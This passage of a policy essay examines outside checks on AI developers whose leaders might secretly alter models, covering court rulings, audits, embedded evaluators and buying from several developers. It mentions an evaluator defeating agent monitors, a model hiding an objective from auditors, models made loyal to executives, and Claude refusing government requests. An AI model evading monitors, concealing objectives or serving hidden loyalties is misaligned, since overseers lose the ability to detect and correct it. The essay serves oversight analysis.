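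The court's reasoning could apply to any company that trains a model for the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says it was enough for the judges that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved the problem. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, the ruling adds to the executive influence over developers that worries Dillingham and colleagues.

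Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California court's order still blocks the first designation, but the second designation lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts.

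### Why the check has to come from outside

Every internal control depends on somebody who can switch it off, and adding reviewers doesn't help if the same person appoints them all. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a leader approves a harmful secret change, and nobody inside the organisation can stop it. Outsiders would have to catch about 90% of these changes to bring the yearly risk of an undetected one down to the earlier limit of about 0.105%.

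No single outsider has to be that good. Two independent checks that each caught 70% would be enough, as with the layered controls described earlier. The people doing the checking could be fallible and even biased, provided the leader couldn't replace them and they didn't share a blind spot. This argument is strong, and nothing in the record of companies or governments refutes it, but it requires outsiders who can see the change, which most current proposals don't guarantee.

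Anyone can read Anthropic's log of changes to its security goals and the system prompts that xAI has published since the unauthorised changes to Grok. But outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish, and a leader who wanted a secret instruction would leave it out of the published copy.

A public log of hashes would be harder to evade if users' devices connected only to servers whose software was in the log. Apple says it has built such a system for the servers behind some of its AI features. An AI developer that did the same for its weights and prompts could not give one customer a different model without leaving a record. But outsiders would see only that something had changed, so somebody would still have to examine each new model.

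Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company, where they can question staff, read internal records and watch how a model is trained. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. A researcher from METR had already worked inside Anthropic earlier that year and defeated its agent monitors.

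Evaluators with this access would have the best chance of noticing that somebody had waived a review or reassigned a reviewer. They would need to see the approvals and logs as well as the finished model, and to be able to publish without permission. Anthropic kept a veto over METR's review of its August risk report, though it didn't use that veto. The company also decides which evaluators get access, and an evaluator who can lose access for asking awkward questions is only partly independent. Staff also have to feel safe talking to evaluators, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissed researchers may have made that harder.

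Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028, so it offers no protection yet. How well it guards against a company's own leader will depend on what the auditors check. If they check whether the company followed its own written plan, they may well find an engineer who skipped the rules, but not a harmful change that the chief executive approved through the proper process. To find that, they would need to examine the change itself. Timing matters too, because with one audit a year, a change made at a random time would be in place for six months on average before an auditor had any chance of finding it.

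Today's reports to regulators reveal less. Delaney and colleagues note that companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release, with little outside scrutiny. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how many people have each level of access and to share records of security violations. They recommend sending this to regulators in confidence, because publishing it would help a malicious insider. That is sensible, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

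**The White House accord.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor with full access could be valuable, but a company can abandon a voluntary promise, and a founder who controls the shareholders' votes can usually replace the board. Trump said he would choose the person who oversees the accord, so it does little to prevent loyalties to the executive branch.

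**An evaluator under Congress.** Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team that would report to Congress and test the models the government uses, including for loyalty to executive officials. No such team exists yet, but it could sit in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. A president couldn't dismiss its staff, though a Congress controlled by his party might cut its budget.

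In the meantime, Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to audit the commercial models that both officials and the public use. This would be useful and fairly cheap, but most researchers can test a closed model only by sending it questions. Dillingham and colleagues themselves cite the exercise in which auditors with only that access missed the hidden objective. Tests of the public Claude also wouldn't show whether Claude Gov was sound.

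**Buying from several developers.** Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. An official could then give two companies' models the same task and see where they disagree, without access to either company's files. A chief executive who made his own company's model loyal to himself would struggle to do the same to a rival's. This works best while several companies have models of similar ability. If one company's models became much better than the rest, its customers would have nothing good enough to compare them with.

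Having models from different developers check one another is a weak safeguard against the government that buys them. A government that can pressure one developer can pressure several, and their models might then agree because they share the same loyalty. The Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier developers in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, but having several suppliers doesn't mean their models check one another's work. It has since designated one of the four a supply chain risk and set itself a deadline of 30 September 2026 to end its dealings with that company.
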